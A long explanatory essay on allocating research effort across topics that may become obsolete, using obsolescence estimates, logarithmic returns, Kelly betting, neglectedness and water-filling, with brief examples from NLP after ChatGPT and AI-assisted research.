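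They also found that obsolescence depends on how many new ideas appear, not only on how many years pass. When they measured a patent's age by the number of later inventions instead of in years, their model's sum of squared errors fell by about 30%. A constant d is therefore a poor assumption if the pace of research is changing. If a topic's rate is 5% a year for five years and then doubles because the field has become twice as productive, its chance of surviving ten years is 47%, compared with 61% if the rate had stayed at 5%.

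Caballero and Jaffe distinguish this loss of usefulness from creative destruction, in which new products reduce the commercial value of old ones. They estimated creative destruction using data on 567 large American firms from 1965 to 1981. In an average industry, a firm that invented nothing lost about 4% of its value each year relative to its industry. In drugs, the figure was about 25%, although they warn that part of the variation between industries arises because patents matter more in some than in others.

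A more recent measure covers individual firms. In *Technological Obsolescence*, Ma started with the patents that a firm had cited in its own patents, leaving out any it owned. He counted how many citations those patents received from other inventors each year. If the count falls from 1,000 to 900 in two years, the firm's technological base has become 10% more obsolete, or about 5% a year. The average rate was 4% to 7% a year. The quarter of firms with the worst rates lost 7% to 16%, while the best quarter lost almost nothing or gained. To check the measure, Ma showed that it closely tracked the hard-disk industry as new kinds of disk replaced old ones.

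Estimates based on research spending are higher. National accounts treat research and development as capital that depreciates, and economists have traditionally assumed a rate of 15% a year. Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, used American government data from 1987 to 2007 and a model of how firms profit from research. They found that the rates in major high-tech industries were generally above 15% and varied by industry. *The Rate of Obsolescence Of Knowledge, Research Gestation Lags* points out that the relevant depreciation is a decline in the revenue the owner can get from the knowledge, rather than physical wear. It estimates this decline from patent renewals, since an owner will stop paying to renew a patent once it brings in too little.

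The table converts these rates into the amount left after ten years, assuming that each rate stays constant.

| What declines | Source | Yearly rate | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of old patents, century average | Caballero and Jaffe | 7% | 50% |
| Usefulness of old patents, 1990 | Caballero and Jaffe | 10–12% | 30–37% |
| Relative value of a firm that stops inventing, average industry | Caballero and Jaffe | 4% | 67% |
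| Relative value of a firm that stops inventing, drugs | Caballero and Jaffe | 25% | 8% |
| Citations to a firm's technological base, average | Ma | 4–7% | 50–67% |
| Citations to a firm's technological base, worst quarter of firms | Ma | 7–16% | 20–50% |
| Research capital, at the traditional rate that Li and Hall generally found too low | Li and Hall | 15% | 22% |

A planner can't simply use one of these numbers as d, partly because the best division of effort depends on how the topics differ. If every topic became obsolete at 7% a year and people used all the results at the same date, the survival probabilities would cancel out of the shares. An average doesn't show how topics differ, and knowing the industry helps only to a limited extent, since more than 60% of the variation in Ma's measure is between firms in the same industry in the same year.

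The measures also capture things other than obsolescence. Inventors may stop citing an old patent because its ideas have become common knowledge, even though later work still builds on them. A firm may lose value because a competitor has produced something better, even though the public has gained. Research spending includes failed projects, which Ma gives as the reason the usual 15% is higher than his own estimate. All three effects raise the measured rate above the rate at which people stop needing successful research.

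People who follow a technology closely may underestimate how quickly it is becoming obsolete. Ma found that financial analysts were too optimistic about the future profits of firms whose technology was in decline. Investors seem to have made the same mistake, since shares in the most obsolescent firms returned about 7% a year less than shares in the least obsolescent. If researchers make similar errors about their own topics, they will overestimate the chance that those topics will still be needed.

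### When to wait for a faster computer

Computing is one of the few areas where tools have improved steadily enough for researchers to calculate when they should wait. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) considers an astronomer with a fixed budget and one large calculation to finish as soon as possible. The budget buys one computer, and the computing power it can buy doubles every 18 months. The astronomer can buy a computer now or wait and buy a faster one.

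If the calculation would take N months on today's computer, then after a wait of w months it will take N × 2^(−w/18) months on a new one. It will therefore finish after

w + N × 2^(−w/18) months.

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term but shortens the second. Computing power grows by about 3.9% a month, which is ln 2 divided by 18, so a month's wait saves about 3.9% of the running time. This is more than a month only if the calculation would take longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A shorter calculation should start immediately. A longer one should wait until new computers can do it in 26 months, which happens after

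26 × ln(N/26) months.

An astronomer whose calculation would take 41.2 months today would finish soonest by waiting one year to start. The calculation would then take another 26 months and finish about three months earlier than if it had started at once. For a ten-year calculation, the best wait is almost 40 months, and the work is done 66 months from now, four and a half years earlier than with an immediate start.

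The 26-month threshold depends entirely on the doubling time. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same rule with a constant of 2.17 years, and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) argues that growth in computing power is still fast but gradually slowing. If the doubling time were three years, the threshold would be 52 months, and many more calculations would be worth starting now.

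More generally, the threshold is one divided by the rate at which the tools improve. If new tools speed up work on a topic by about 10% a year, only projects that would take more than ten years should wait. But research differs from the astronomer's calculation. Research projects often produce useful results along the way, and researchers can usually adopt a new tool halfway through. The astronomer gets nothing from a half-finished calculation and can't move it to a new computer. If moving it were possible and new computers were free, there would be no reason to wait. The astronomer can also rely on chip companies to improve the computers in the meantime, but tools that come from work on the topic itself won't improve if everyone waits.

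The calculation also leaves out the value of having an answer early. The builders of the special-purpose computer for studying stars could have waited a few years for a cheaper machine, but they would have had no results in the meantime. Starting early can be right even when someone will later be able to repeat the work at almost no cost.

### Research on demand

The economist Joshua Gans thinks AI may remove the reason for doing much research in advance. In *What will AI do to (p)research?*, he calls academic research "presearch" because people work on questions that someone might one day need to answer. Most of the results are never used. Doing the work in advance makes sense as long as research is slow and expensive, because a person who needs an answer can search for it in the existing literature. If AI can produce answers on request, the research can wait until someone needs it. Gans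 suggests that repeating the research might even become cheaper than looking up the result.

Gans had tried this on an old idea about whether time travellers could make money in financial markets. He discussed it for half an hour with GPT-o1-pro, an OpenAI model, which then took five minutes to write a formal model and a proof. He checked the proof and found it essentially correct. He had drafted a short paper within about an hour, and *Economics Letters* accepted it after one round of review. When he asked the AI to check the revised paper, it found a loose point about discounting that the human reviewer had missed.

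Whether his argument holds depends mainly on the cost of delay. Doing the research in advance is worthwhile if

cost now < chance of need × (cost later + loss from waiting for the answer).

Suppose a piece of research takes 100 hours and has a 5% chance of being needed. If it would also take 100 hours later, doing it in advance is worthwhile only if waiting for a needed answer would be as bad as losing more than 1,900 hours of work. If AI reduces the later work to one hour, this threshold rises only to 1,999 hours, because there was only a 5% chance of having to do that work. Getting the answer within an hour matters more, because it may reduce the loss from waiting to almost nothing.

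But AI also reduces the time needed to do research in advance. If the work takes one hour whether it is done now or later, doing it now is worthwhile if waiting would lose more than 19 hours. Advance research could therefore still make sense for emergencies, where even a short delay is very harmful.

Gans limits his claim to research that AI can physically do on demand, and he says some presearch will still be worth doing. Even a very good AI can't do a study on demand if it has to follow patients for twenty years. People also have to know a question exists before they can ask it, and the discovery that a chemical is dangerous often creates the need for more research on it. His own paper is a favourable case for the argument because it was short and theoretical, it needed no data, and he knew enough to check it. The model had also been trained on literature that people had written in advance.

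### Natural language processing after ChatGPT

Natural language processing shows how a general method can make many research topics unnecessary at once. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers about this change. In 2020, Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. He tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics, and it seemed to him that he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI felt that many of the problems his colleagues were working on had disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, pointed out that researchers are used to losing a single project to a competitor, but this time whole types of research had ended.

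Most language researchers didn't foresee that transformers would make their topics unnecessary. When the transformer appeared in 2017, McCoy's research team dismissed it as a passing fad. There were some signs, however. Many researchers dropped their projects when Google released BERT the following year, and Sam Bowman, who checked submissions to a public leaderboard, noticed that more and more of the progress came from scaling up old or simple ideas. But nobody had an equivalent of the 18-month doubling time that a student in 2017 could have used to judge whether a five-year dissertation was worth starting.

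For a planner who only adds up expected benefits, it makes no difference whether ten topics become obsolete together or one after another. But when topics become obsolete together, the past is a worse guide to the future. A field can go for years with hardly any topics becoming obsolete, and then one general method can replace a large part of it. An estimate of d from the quiet years would have been close to zero.

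Researchers abandoned some topics that were not obsolete. McCoy said that some kinds of work had become uninteresting and that others were no longer practical for academics. Work that only large companies can afford may still be needed, but other people will do it. Employers also changed direction. Hugging Face had mostly let its researchers choose their own topics, but it dismissed part of its research team. Nazneen Rajani's manager there recommended that she work either on building large models or on training them to follow instructions. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen remembers her group deciding earlier that they would have to work on BERT because it was popular.

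The new systems also use some of the older work. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, had existed for some time before 2017. By contrast, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalls one of the transformer's inventors stressing that its design used no insights from language. Decades of work on the structure of language therefore contributed much less to the design. The new models have still made that work more useful, because linguists can now, according to McCoy, test questions that used to be largely philosophical.

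The researchers still disagree about how much of the field is obsolete. Rogers doesn't think language models have solved the problem of language, and Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gives an example of what remains. A maths problem about dividing a key lime pie makes little sense to Hindi speakers who have never heard of one, even if the translation is perfect. This is a difficulty for the many people in India who planned, after ChatGPT appeared, to let models work in English and translate the output. Bali became more interested in such difficulties after ChatGPT.

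## The best shares under logarithmic returns

When returns are logarithmic and the planner has a survival probability for each topic, the best share of effort for a topic is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

### Deriving the shares

Suppose a field has X researcher-years to divide among n topics, and topic i gets xᵢ of them. If the topic is needed, this work produces a benefit of vᵢ × ln(xᵢ) plus a constant, so each doubling of effort adds about 0.69 × vᵢ. Multiplying by the survival probability sᵢ gives the expected benefit from the topic, and the planner wants to make the sum over all topics as large as possible:

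s₁v₁ ln(x₁) + s₂v₂ ln(x₂) + … + sₙvₙ ln(xₙ), where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X.

The constants don't appear in this sum because they are the same for every division of effort. Let wᵢ stand for the weight sᵢvᵢ. One more year on topic i then adds about wᵢ/xᵢ. By the equal-marginal-value rule, the best plan makes this amount the same for every topic. Call the common value m:

wᵢ/xᵢ = m, which means that xᵢ = wᵢ/m.

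The effort on every topic is its weight divided by the same number, so effort is proportional to weight. The budget determines what m is. If W is the sum of all the weights, the efforts add up to W/m, and they also have to add up to X. So m is W/X, and

xᵢ = X × wᵢ/W.

So far, this shows only that no small change would improve the plan. To rule out every other plan, let pᵢ = wᵢ/W be the shares from the formula, and let bᵢ be any other shares that add up to 1. Switching from pᵢ to bᵢ changes the expected benefit by W times the sum of pᵢ × ln(bᵢ/pᵢ). Since ln t is at most t − 1, and equals t − 1 only when t is 1, each term in the sum is at most pᵢ × (bᵢ/pᵢ − 1), which is bᵢ − pᵢ. These differences add up to zero because both sets of shares add up to 1, so switching to any different shares reduces the expected benefit.

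### The shares in some simple cases

In the running example, A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.1, so B's share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Out of 100 researcher-years, 90.9 go to A and 9.1 to B. One more year would then add about 0.011 on either topic (1/90.9 on A, 0.1/9.1 on B).

The table compares this with other values for B and with the best plan under constant returns. Every row assumes that A is certain to be needed.

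| B's survival probability | B's value if needed, compared with A's | B's share, logarithmic returns | B's share, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | same | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | same | 33% | 0% |
| 90% | same | 47% | 0% |
| 9% | ten times | 47% | 0% |
| 10% | ten times | 50% | any share is equally good |
| 11% | ten times | 52% | 100% |

Under constant returns, B gets none of the effort at a survival probability of 9% and all of it at 11%, though few planners could tell those probabilities apart. Under logarithmic returns, going from 9% to 11% changes B's share by only five percentage points.

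The shares don't depend on the size of the budget. With 1,000 researcher-years, B would get 91. This is a special feature of the logarithm. In the opening example, where years came in blocks of ten, B got nothing until A had received 90 years. Changing all the survival probabilities by the same factor, such as halving them, wouldn't affect the shares either.

Topics that deserve little effort individually can deserve a lot together. Suppose that, besides A, the field has ten topics like B, each with a 10% chance of being needed. The weights now add up to 2, so A gets half of the effort and each of the others gets 5%. This split is still the best plan, even though half of the field's work may turn out to be unnecessary. If the ten outcomes are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten topics will be needed.

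### What a wrong division costs

The proof also gives the loss from choosing the wrong shares, which is the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/bᵢ). This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the two sets of shares are identical. *Log-Optimality, Kelly Betting, and Universal Portfolios* (2026), a set of Georgia Tech lecture notes, uses it to prove the corresponding result for gambling.

We can express this loss as wasted effort. Multiplying the whole budget by c, with the shares unchanged, adds W × ln(c) to the expected benefit. A divergence of D therefore reduces the expected benefit as much as multiplying the budget by e^(−D) would. For the running example, where B's best share is 9.1%, the losses are as follows:

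| Share that B gets | Equivalent cut in the total budget |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 9.1% | none |
| 20% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 32% |

A planner who gives B half or twice its best share therefore loses little. When the error is small, the loss grows roughly with its square. Suppose that exactly one of two equally valuable topics will matter, and a planner who thinks them equally likely divides the effort evenly. If a better reading of the evidence would give one of them a 51% chance, the even split loses as much as a 0.02% cut in the budget would. If it would give one of them 60%, the loss is equivalent to a 2% cut, a hundred times as much for an error ten times as large. Learning for certain which topic will matter would be as good as doubling the budget. Refining an estimate by one percentage point is therefore rarely worth much research, but finding out whether an estimate is badly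 wrong may be well worth it.

The table has no row for a share of zero because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a plan with no work on B would get a score of minus infinity. In reality, the field would lose only the benefit B might have brought.

### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proved the same result for a gambler who receives the outcomes of baseball games over a private wire before other people know them and can still bet at even money. Noise on the line makes some of the reports wrong.

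Suppose 60% of the reports are right. If the gambler bets everything each time, his expected capital grows by 20% per bet, which is the highest possible rate. But after ten bets he has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times his original capital and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If he keeps betting this way, he is certain to go broke eventually.

Kelly instead looked for the fixed fraction of capital that makes the gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. Each bet multiplies his capital by some number. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of those numbers. When 60% of the reports are right, the best fraction is 20%. Betting 20% has the same effect as putting 60% of his capital on the reported winner and 40% on the other team. Either way, he ends up with 1.2 times his capital if the report is right and 0.8 times if it is wrong.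 His capital then grows by about 2% per bet.

The link to research is easiest to see in a horse race. Suppose that horse i wins with probability pᵢ and pays oᵢ dollars for each dollar bet on it, and that the gambler puts a share bᵢ of his capital on it. If he bets all his capital, his growth rate is

sum of pᵢ × ln(bᵢoᵢ) = sum of pᵢ × ln(bᵢ) + sum of pᵢ × ln(oᵢ).

The bettor cannot change the last sum, because it contains only the probabilities and the odds. The sum before it is the one the research planner maximizes, with probabilities in place of weights and money in place of researcher-years. He should therefore bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, whatever the odds.

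*Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) gives an example of how strange this can look. Three horses have chances of 10%, 30% and 60%, and they pay 100, 10 and 1.5 dollars per dollar bet. The gambler bets 10%, 30% and 60% of his money on them. Most of his money is on the horse with the worst expected return, 90 cents per dollar bet, and if that horse wins, he is left with 90% of what he started with. If the payout on the first horse rose from 100 dollars to 1,000, he would still bet only 10% on it. This holds only when payouts are high enough to make betting all his money worthwhile, as they are here. With lower payouts, he keeps some money back and the odds do affect his bets.

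In research, the value of a topic does affect its share, because v multiplies the logarithm, while the odds are inside it. Higher productivity is the research equivalent of better odds. If better equipment lets people working on B do two years' work in one, the benefit becomes v × ln(2x), which is v × ln(x) plus a constant, so B's best share doesn't change. Similarly, if researchers on B cost twice as much to employ, B should get the same share of the money, which will pay for half as many years of work. Faster work is a reason to give B more people only if it also raises the benefit of each doubling.

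### Research output and attitudes to risk

In finance, the curve usually describes an investor's attitude to risk. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (Markov, 2025) describes utility, the measure of how much an investor values an outcome, as a transformation that encodes preferences about profit and risk. Someone with logarithmic utility in money gains as much utility from doubling $1,000 as from doubling $1 million. Such a person would bet as Kelly recommends even in a single race.

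Kelly wrote that his reason for using the logarithm "has nothing to do with" the value the gambler puts on money, and comes instead from the way repeated bets multiply. *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* disagrees, arguing that any good case for the formula has to imply at some point that utility is logarithmic in money. According to Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, the economist Paul Samuelson considered the formula arbitrary and subjective and kept it out of mainstream economics, while the information theorist Tom Cover showed that it maximizes long-term wealth and minimizes the risk of ruin. Kelly accepted that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the best strategy would depend on how the gambler compared being broke with having a fortune.

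A research planner doesn't have to take a side, because the logarithm in the research problem describes how much useful work a topic produces. A second year on the same topic produces less than the first, so even a planner who is neutral about risk will divide the effort. A gambler who is neutral about risk will instead bet everything on the horse with the highest expected return, because a second dollar on it would bring as much as the first. Kelly gives this advice for a gambler who has one dollar to bet each week and can't reinvest his winnings.

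The two problems also differ when nothing is uncertain. An investor who knows how every asset will perform should, as Markov points out, put all the money into the best one. But a research planner who knows that two equally valuable topics will both be needed should still divide the effort equally between them.

Investors also have to consider whether their assets tend to fall together. The research formula has no term for correlations between topics, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the outcomes depend on one another.

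A risk-averse planner would usually give B less than 9%. When B is needed, the field benefits from its work on both topics, so these are already the better outcomes, and a risk-averse planner values further improvements to them less. The effect would reverse if B were needed mainly when things had gone badly for some other reason. For example, if a treatment for a disease were needed only when the vaccine failed, a risk-averse health ministry might give the treatment more than its proportional share.

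### The chance that a topic is the best

A simpler rule requires no separate estimates of value. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, reportedly suggested it in conversation, saying he thought it was a theorem. It applies when projects have logarithmic returns and people don't know how valuable each project is but expect most of their impact to come from whichever turns out to be best. As a first approximation, they should then divide their resources among the projects in proportion to how likely they think each one is to be the best.

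A critic replied with a counterexample in which several projects are all unlikely to succeed and have the same expected value at every level of funding. One is ten times as likely to succeed as all the others combined, but is worth correspondingly less if it does. Two projects are very unlikely to both succeed, so if any project succeeds, it will almost certainly be the only one, and therefore the best. Kokotajlo's rule therefore gives ten elevenths of the money, or about 91%, to the likeliest project. But the projects have identical expected value curves, so the best plan divides the money evenly.

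Topic C has a 10% chance of being needed and a value of 1 if it is, while topic D has a 1% chance of being needed and a value of 10. Both have a weight of 0.1, so each should get half of the effort. If the two chances are independent, D is the best topic whenever it is needed, which is 1% of the time, and C is the best when it is needed and D is not, which is 9.9% of the time. Dividing the effort in proportion to their chances of being best would give C 91%, and the expected value would be the same as from an even split of 42% less effort.

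The rule fails here because it counts how often a topic is the best but leaves out how much it is worth when it is. One can repair it by adding that information. If nearly all of a topic's expected value comes from the cases where it is the best, its weight is approximately

chance of being the best × average value when it is the best.

This is 9.9% × 1 for C and 1% × 10 for D, so the two are almost equal again. Kokotajlo's rule gives the right shares if the average value is the same for every topic. If a few topics are worth far more than the rest (a heavy-tailed distribution), the best topic is more likely to account for most of the impact, but those averages needn't be equal.

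The rule is exact when just one topic will matter and all the topics would have the same value v if needed. The chance that a topic is the best is then its survival probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to v, and each topic's share is sᵢv/v, or sᵢ. A person who is 80% sure that one of two research strategies is right, and 20% sure that the other is, should spend 80% of their time on the likelier one. If the other strategy would be worth three times as much, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and its share rises from 20% to 43%.

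In this special case, the planner's problem is the same as Kelly's gambler's. The running example is different because A is certain to be needed and B may be needed as well. When both are needed, the two topics tie, so Kokotajlo's rule doesn't give a definite answer without a way to break ties.

### What the result assumes

The calculation adds up the benefits of the topics, so it assumes that progress on one doesn't change the value of progress on another. This is false for two treatments for the same disease, because a good result on one makes the other less useful. It is also false for a drug and a test that identifies the patients it would help, because each makes the other more useful. When topics interact like this, the value of another year of work on B depends on how much progress the field has made on A, so B doesn't have a fixed weight. This dependence matters most when two topics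 are alternative ways to reach the same goal.

The total budget also must not depend on how the planner divides it. It would if work on an unusual topic attracted donors or students who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Suppose that each year spent on B brings in another half-year of effort that the field can use on any topic. A year on B then uses up only half a year of the field's effort, and the best amount of work on B doubles from 9 years to 18. But if the new people could work only on B, they would have the same effect as higher productivity on B, and the planner should still assign 9 of the original 100 years to it. Researchers must also be able to change topics, because otherwise a planner who controls only A's specialists can't give 9% of their time to B.

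The formula also assumes that the field's own choices don't affect survival probabilities. If work on A might produce a general method that also solves B's problem, a year on A has a benefit that A's weight leaves out, and it makes separate work on B less likely to be needed. A's share should then be higher than the formula gives. The assumption is safer when obsolescence comes from outside the field, as it did for makers of computer vacuum tubes when other engineers developed transistors.

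The formula applies only if returns are logarithmic at the amounts of effort the plan assigns, and Cotton-Barratt claims this only "over a reasonable range." The formula gives some effort to every topic with a positive weight. A topic as valuable as A but with a 0.1% chance of being needed would get about five weeks out of 100 researcher-years, which may not be enough to read the existing literature. It would be better to drop such a topic, or to give it enough time to produce something if there is good reason to expect unusually valuable first results. If returns follow a different curve, the best shares change even for topics that get plenty of effort.

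Finally, the formula assumes that nobody else has worked on the topics or will do so before the results are needed. If other people put e years into a topic, the benefit is v × ln(e + x), and the first year that the planner adds is no longer extremely valuable. The planner may then put nothing into that topic. Kelly's gambler may likewise bet nothing on some horses when the racetrack keeps part of every bet and he holds some cash in reserve. He has the cash whichever horse wins, so it works like money already bet on every horse.

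## Neglectedness and the next researcher

A planner can use the proportional shares to divide effort in a field that starts with no researchers. Usually the field already has some, and the best topic for the next researcher depends on each topic's neglectedness, meaning how little total effort it has received and is likely to receive before anyone needs its results.

If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more year on a topic is the topic's weight, s × v, divided by its total effort. So if two topics have the same weight, the next year is worth more on the more neglected one.

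### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The term comes from a framework for comparing problems such as malaria and climate change. According to the wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours uses that version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three factors:

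- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person or dollar.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in effort adds about 0.01 × v however much work people have already done. Importance times tractability therefore stays constant, and only neglectedness changes as people join. Under other returns, tractability changes too, so an old tractability score can become wrong. Multiplying importance by the survival probability s accounts for obsolescence. Under logarithmic returns, the product of the three factors is then s × v divided by total effort.

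The percentages cancel, and *Against neglectedness* (2017), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this makes them irrelevant. But the factors can still be useful if they are easier to estimate separately, and it is much easier to count the people working on a topic than to guess directly what one more person would achieve. The essay also points out that the first person on an untouched problem increases its resources by an infinite percentage. 80,000 Hours avoids this in practice by assuming that any problem already attracts at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

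Value and effort also have to be measured for the same topic. Suppose a topic has 98 people and a weight of 1, and someone splits it into 49 equal subtopics with two people each. Each subtopic has a weight of 1/49, so the next person is worth (1/49)/2, or 1/98, the same as before the split. But someone who counted only the two people in a subtopic and used the value of the whole topic would overestimate the next person's value by a factor of 49.

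### The next person on B

In the running example, where B has a 10% chance of being needed, suppose 98 people work on A and 2 on B. A little more effort is worth 1/98 per person, or about 0.010, on A and 0.1/2, or 0.05, on B. The next researcher is therefore about 4.9 times as valuable on B, even though B will probably become obsolete.

This figure applies to a small addition. Adding a whole person increases B's team by half, enough for returns to diminish noticeably. The exact benefit is 0.1 × ln(3/2) on B and ln(99/98) on A, a ratio of 4.0.

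The advantage shrinks as people join B and disappears when B has 9.8 people, because 0.1/9.8 equals 1/98. Since only whole people can join, the first eight newcomers should go to B and the ninth to A.

80,000 Hours would express the same comparison in points, with two points for every factor of ten. B gains 3.4 points for being 49 times as neglected as A but loses 2 for its lower survival probability, so it ends up 1.4 points ahead. Because the scores are so imprecise, 80,000 Hours regards a difference of 3 points or less as more like a close call. A factor of 4.9 would therefore not settle the choice between A and B if the estimates behind it were that rough.

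### Dividing new effort when some work exists

A planner with many new researchers needs a rule for dividing all of them among the topics. Suppose topic i already has kᵢ years of work that the planner cannot reassign, and the planner adds xᵢ new years. The benefit from topic i is wᵢ × ln(kᵢ + xᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight s × v. One more year is worth wᵢ/(kᵢ + xᵢ).

In the best plan, every topic that gets new effort ends up with the same marginal value, λ. A topic whose next year is worth less than λ before the planner adds anything should get nothing. So for each topic,

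x = max(0, s × v/λ − k).

The planner chooses λ so that the new years add up to the budget. A lower λ increases effort on every active topic and may extend effort to topics that were getting none.

Engineers call this rule water-filling and use it to divide a transmitter's power among channels with different amounts of noise. For research, each topic is a vertical section of a tank. The section is as wide as the topic's weight, and its floor is at a height of k divided by the weight. Water poured into the tank runs to the lowest sections first and settles at the same level, 1/λ, in every section it reaches. The volume of water in a section is the new effort for that topic. A topic with a lot of existing work for its weight has a high floor and may get no new effort.

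For example, suppose the field has 20 more years of effort to divide, and A already has 30 years and B has 1. The total will be 51 years, and B's proportional share is 51/11, or 4.6. B already has 1, so it should get 3.6 of the 20 new years, or 18%. This is twice B's usual 9% share because the new effort also has to make up for the earlier neglect.

If A and B instead already have 10 years of work each, B should get none of the new effort. After all 20 new years go to A, another year there is worth 1/30, while the first new year on B is worth 0.1/10, or 1/100. B would need a survival probability above one third to get any new effort. Of the 40 years of past and new work combined, B's ideal share is only 3.6, so the field has already done more work on B than it should have.

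The table shows B's share of the 20 new years for other survival probabilities.

| B's survival probability | A has 30 years, B has 1 | A and B have 10 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 0% |
| 33⅓% | 59% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 100% | 32% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

With equal values, the threshold for B is its existing work divided by the total work A would have if it got the whole budget. That is 1/50, or 2%, in the first case and 10/30, or about 33%, in the second. A larger budget lowers the threshold. If A and B have 10 years of existing work each and B's survival probability is 10%, the field should add to B only if it has more than 90 new years to allocate. The size of the budget can therefore determine whether a doubtful topic in an old field gets any new work, although it made no difference to the shares in a new field.

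Existing work can be hard to measure because people contribute to topics without intending to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where few people study how to prevent the causes, but biomedical researchers in general probably account for most of the progress. If A's researchers had produced the equivalent of eight people's work on B as a side effect, B would effectively have ten people instead of two, and it would lose its advantage for the next researcher. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and assigns a lower tractability to such problems. Done consistently, this gives the same answer, because doubling direct effort from two people to four raises the effective total only from 10 to 12.

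### Later work that adds and later work that multiplies

Neglectedness also depends on work that nobody has done yet. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future, beyond avoiding extreme scores and considering where resources are heading. If returns are logarithmic, how much later work affects neglectedness depends on how it combines with present work.

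If later researchers do R years of the same kind of work, the total benefit is v × ln(x + R), and one more year of work now is worth v/(x + R). With 10 years of present work and 990 years of later work, this is v/1,000, compared with v/10 if there were no later work. The later work reduces the value of another year of work now a hundredfold, even though the topic is just as important, because later researchers would have solved its easy problems anyway.

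Later work can also multiply present work. Suppose later researchers build on what people already understand, so that each year of present work becomes m years' worth of progress. The benefit is then v × ln(m × x). Like better equipment, the multiplier only adds a constant to v × ln(x), so one more year now is still worth v/x. If m is 100, 10 years of present work lead to the equivalent of 1,000 years, the same total as in the additive case, but an eleventh year now would add 100 years instead of 1.

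*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) applies this distinction to research on making AI safe. In the additive model, solving the problem takes a fixed amount of research, and AI systems will later do more of it than humans, so human work now makes only a marginal difference. In the multiplicative model, humans become research managers, and progress depends on how well they can direct and judge the AI systems' work. The essay suggests that each unit of expertise people build now might then be worth ten times as much later.

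Whether a multiplier raises the value of present work depends on the returns. Under constant returns, the tenfold gain is right, because each year of present work leads to ten years' worth of progress and every year of progress is worth the same. Under logarithmic returns, the later progress is ten times as large but each unit of it is worth a tenth as much, so the multiplier doesn't change the value of present work. The additive case also depends on the returns, since 990 later years wouldn't reduce the value of present work if every year added the same benefit.

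| | Constant returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Later work adds R years | value of a year now is unchanged | value falls by a factor of (x + R)/x |
| Later work multiplies x by m | value rises by a factor of m | value is unchanged |

For a planner who assumes logarithmic returns, the distinction matters at least as much as the survival probability, s. A hundredfold loss from additive work has the same effect as lowering s from 100% to 1%. The next table shows how a new field should divide 100 researcher-years between A and B, with B's survival probability fixed at 10%.

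| What later researchers do | B's share of the 100 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Add 990 years to each topic | 0% |
| Add 990 years to A only | 99% |
| Add 990 years to B only | 0% |
| Multiply the work on either or both by 100 | 9% |

B's share can go from nothing to almost everything even if the estimate of whether it will be needed stays the same. By comparison, with no later work, raising its survival probability from 10% to 50% raises its share from 9% to 33%. If each topic will receive another 990 years of work, the 100 years being divided now hardly affect either total. Logarithmic returns are then almost constant, so B gets no effort unless its survival probability exceeds 91%.

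Obsolescence lowers s, while work that others will do later raises R. Counting the same event in both places would penalize B twice.

Uncertainty about R favours present work. Suppose 10 years of present work, with R equally likely to be 0 or 990. One more year is worth v/10 in the first case and v/1,000 in the second, an average of about v/20. Using the average R of 495 would instead give v/505, about a twenty-fifth of the correct value. As in Cotton-Barratt's portfolio argument, an unlikely case in which little other work gets done can provide most of the value.

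The formula with R assumes that people use the results only after the later work is finished. If the results are useful for ten years before the 990 years of later work are finished and for ten years afterwards, present work keeps its full value for the first ten years, so additive later work removes only about half of present work's total value.

Real cases probably fall between the two models. Suppose that 10% more present work would make later researchers about 1% more productive. With 10 years of work now and 990 later, one more year now is worth about 0.011v. That is eleven times its value in the purely additive case, but only about a ninth of its value with no later work. Even a weak effect on later productivity can therefore account for most of the value of present work.

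Replies to the 2025 essay show how hard it is to tell which model applies. One person doubted that human supervision would remain the limit for long, and expected more from general methods of overseeing AI, which would help with every topic. Another found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer themselves, because they could then recognize a wrong answer. This experience supports the multiplicative model for the systems of the time, but better checking tools could make the user's own knowledge matter less.

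### The field's shares and one person's choice

If a field should have 9% of its people on B but has 98 people on A and 2 on B, a newcomer would contribute more by working only on B than by dividing their own time in the ideal proportion. A full year on B would be worth about three times as much as about a month on B and eleven months on A.

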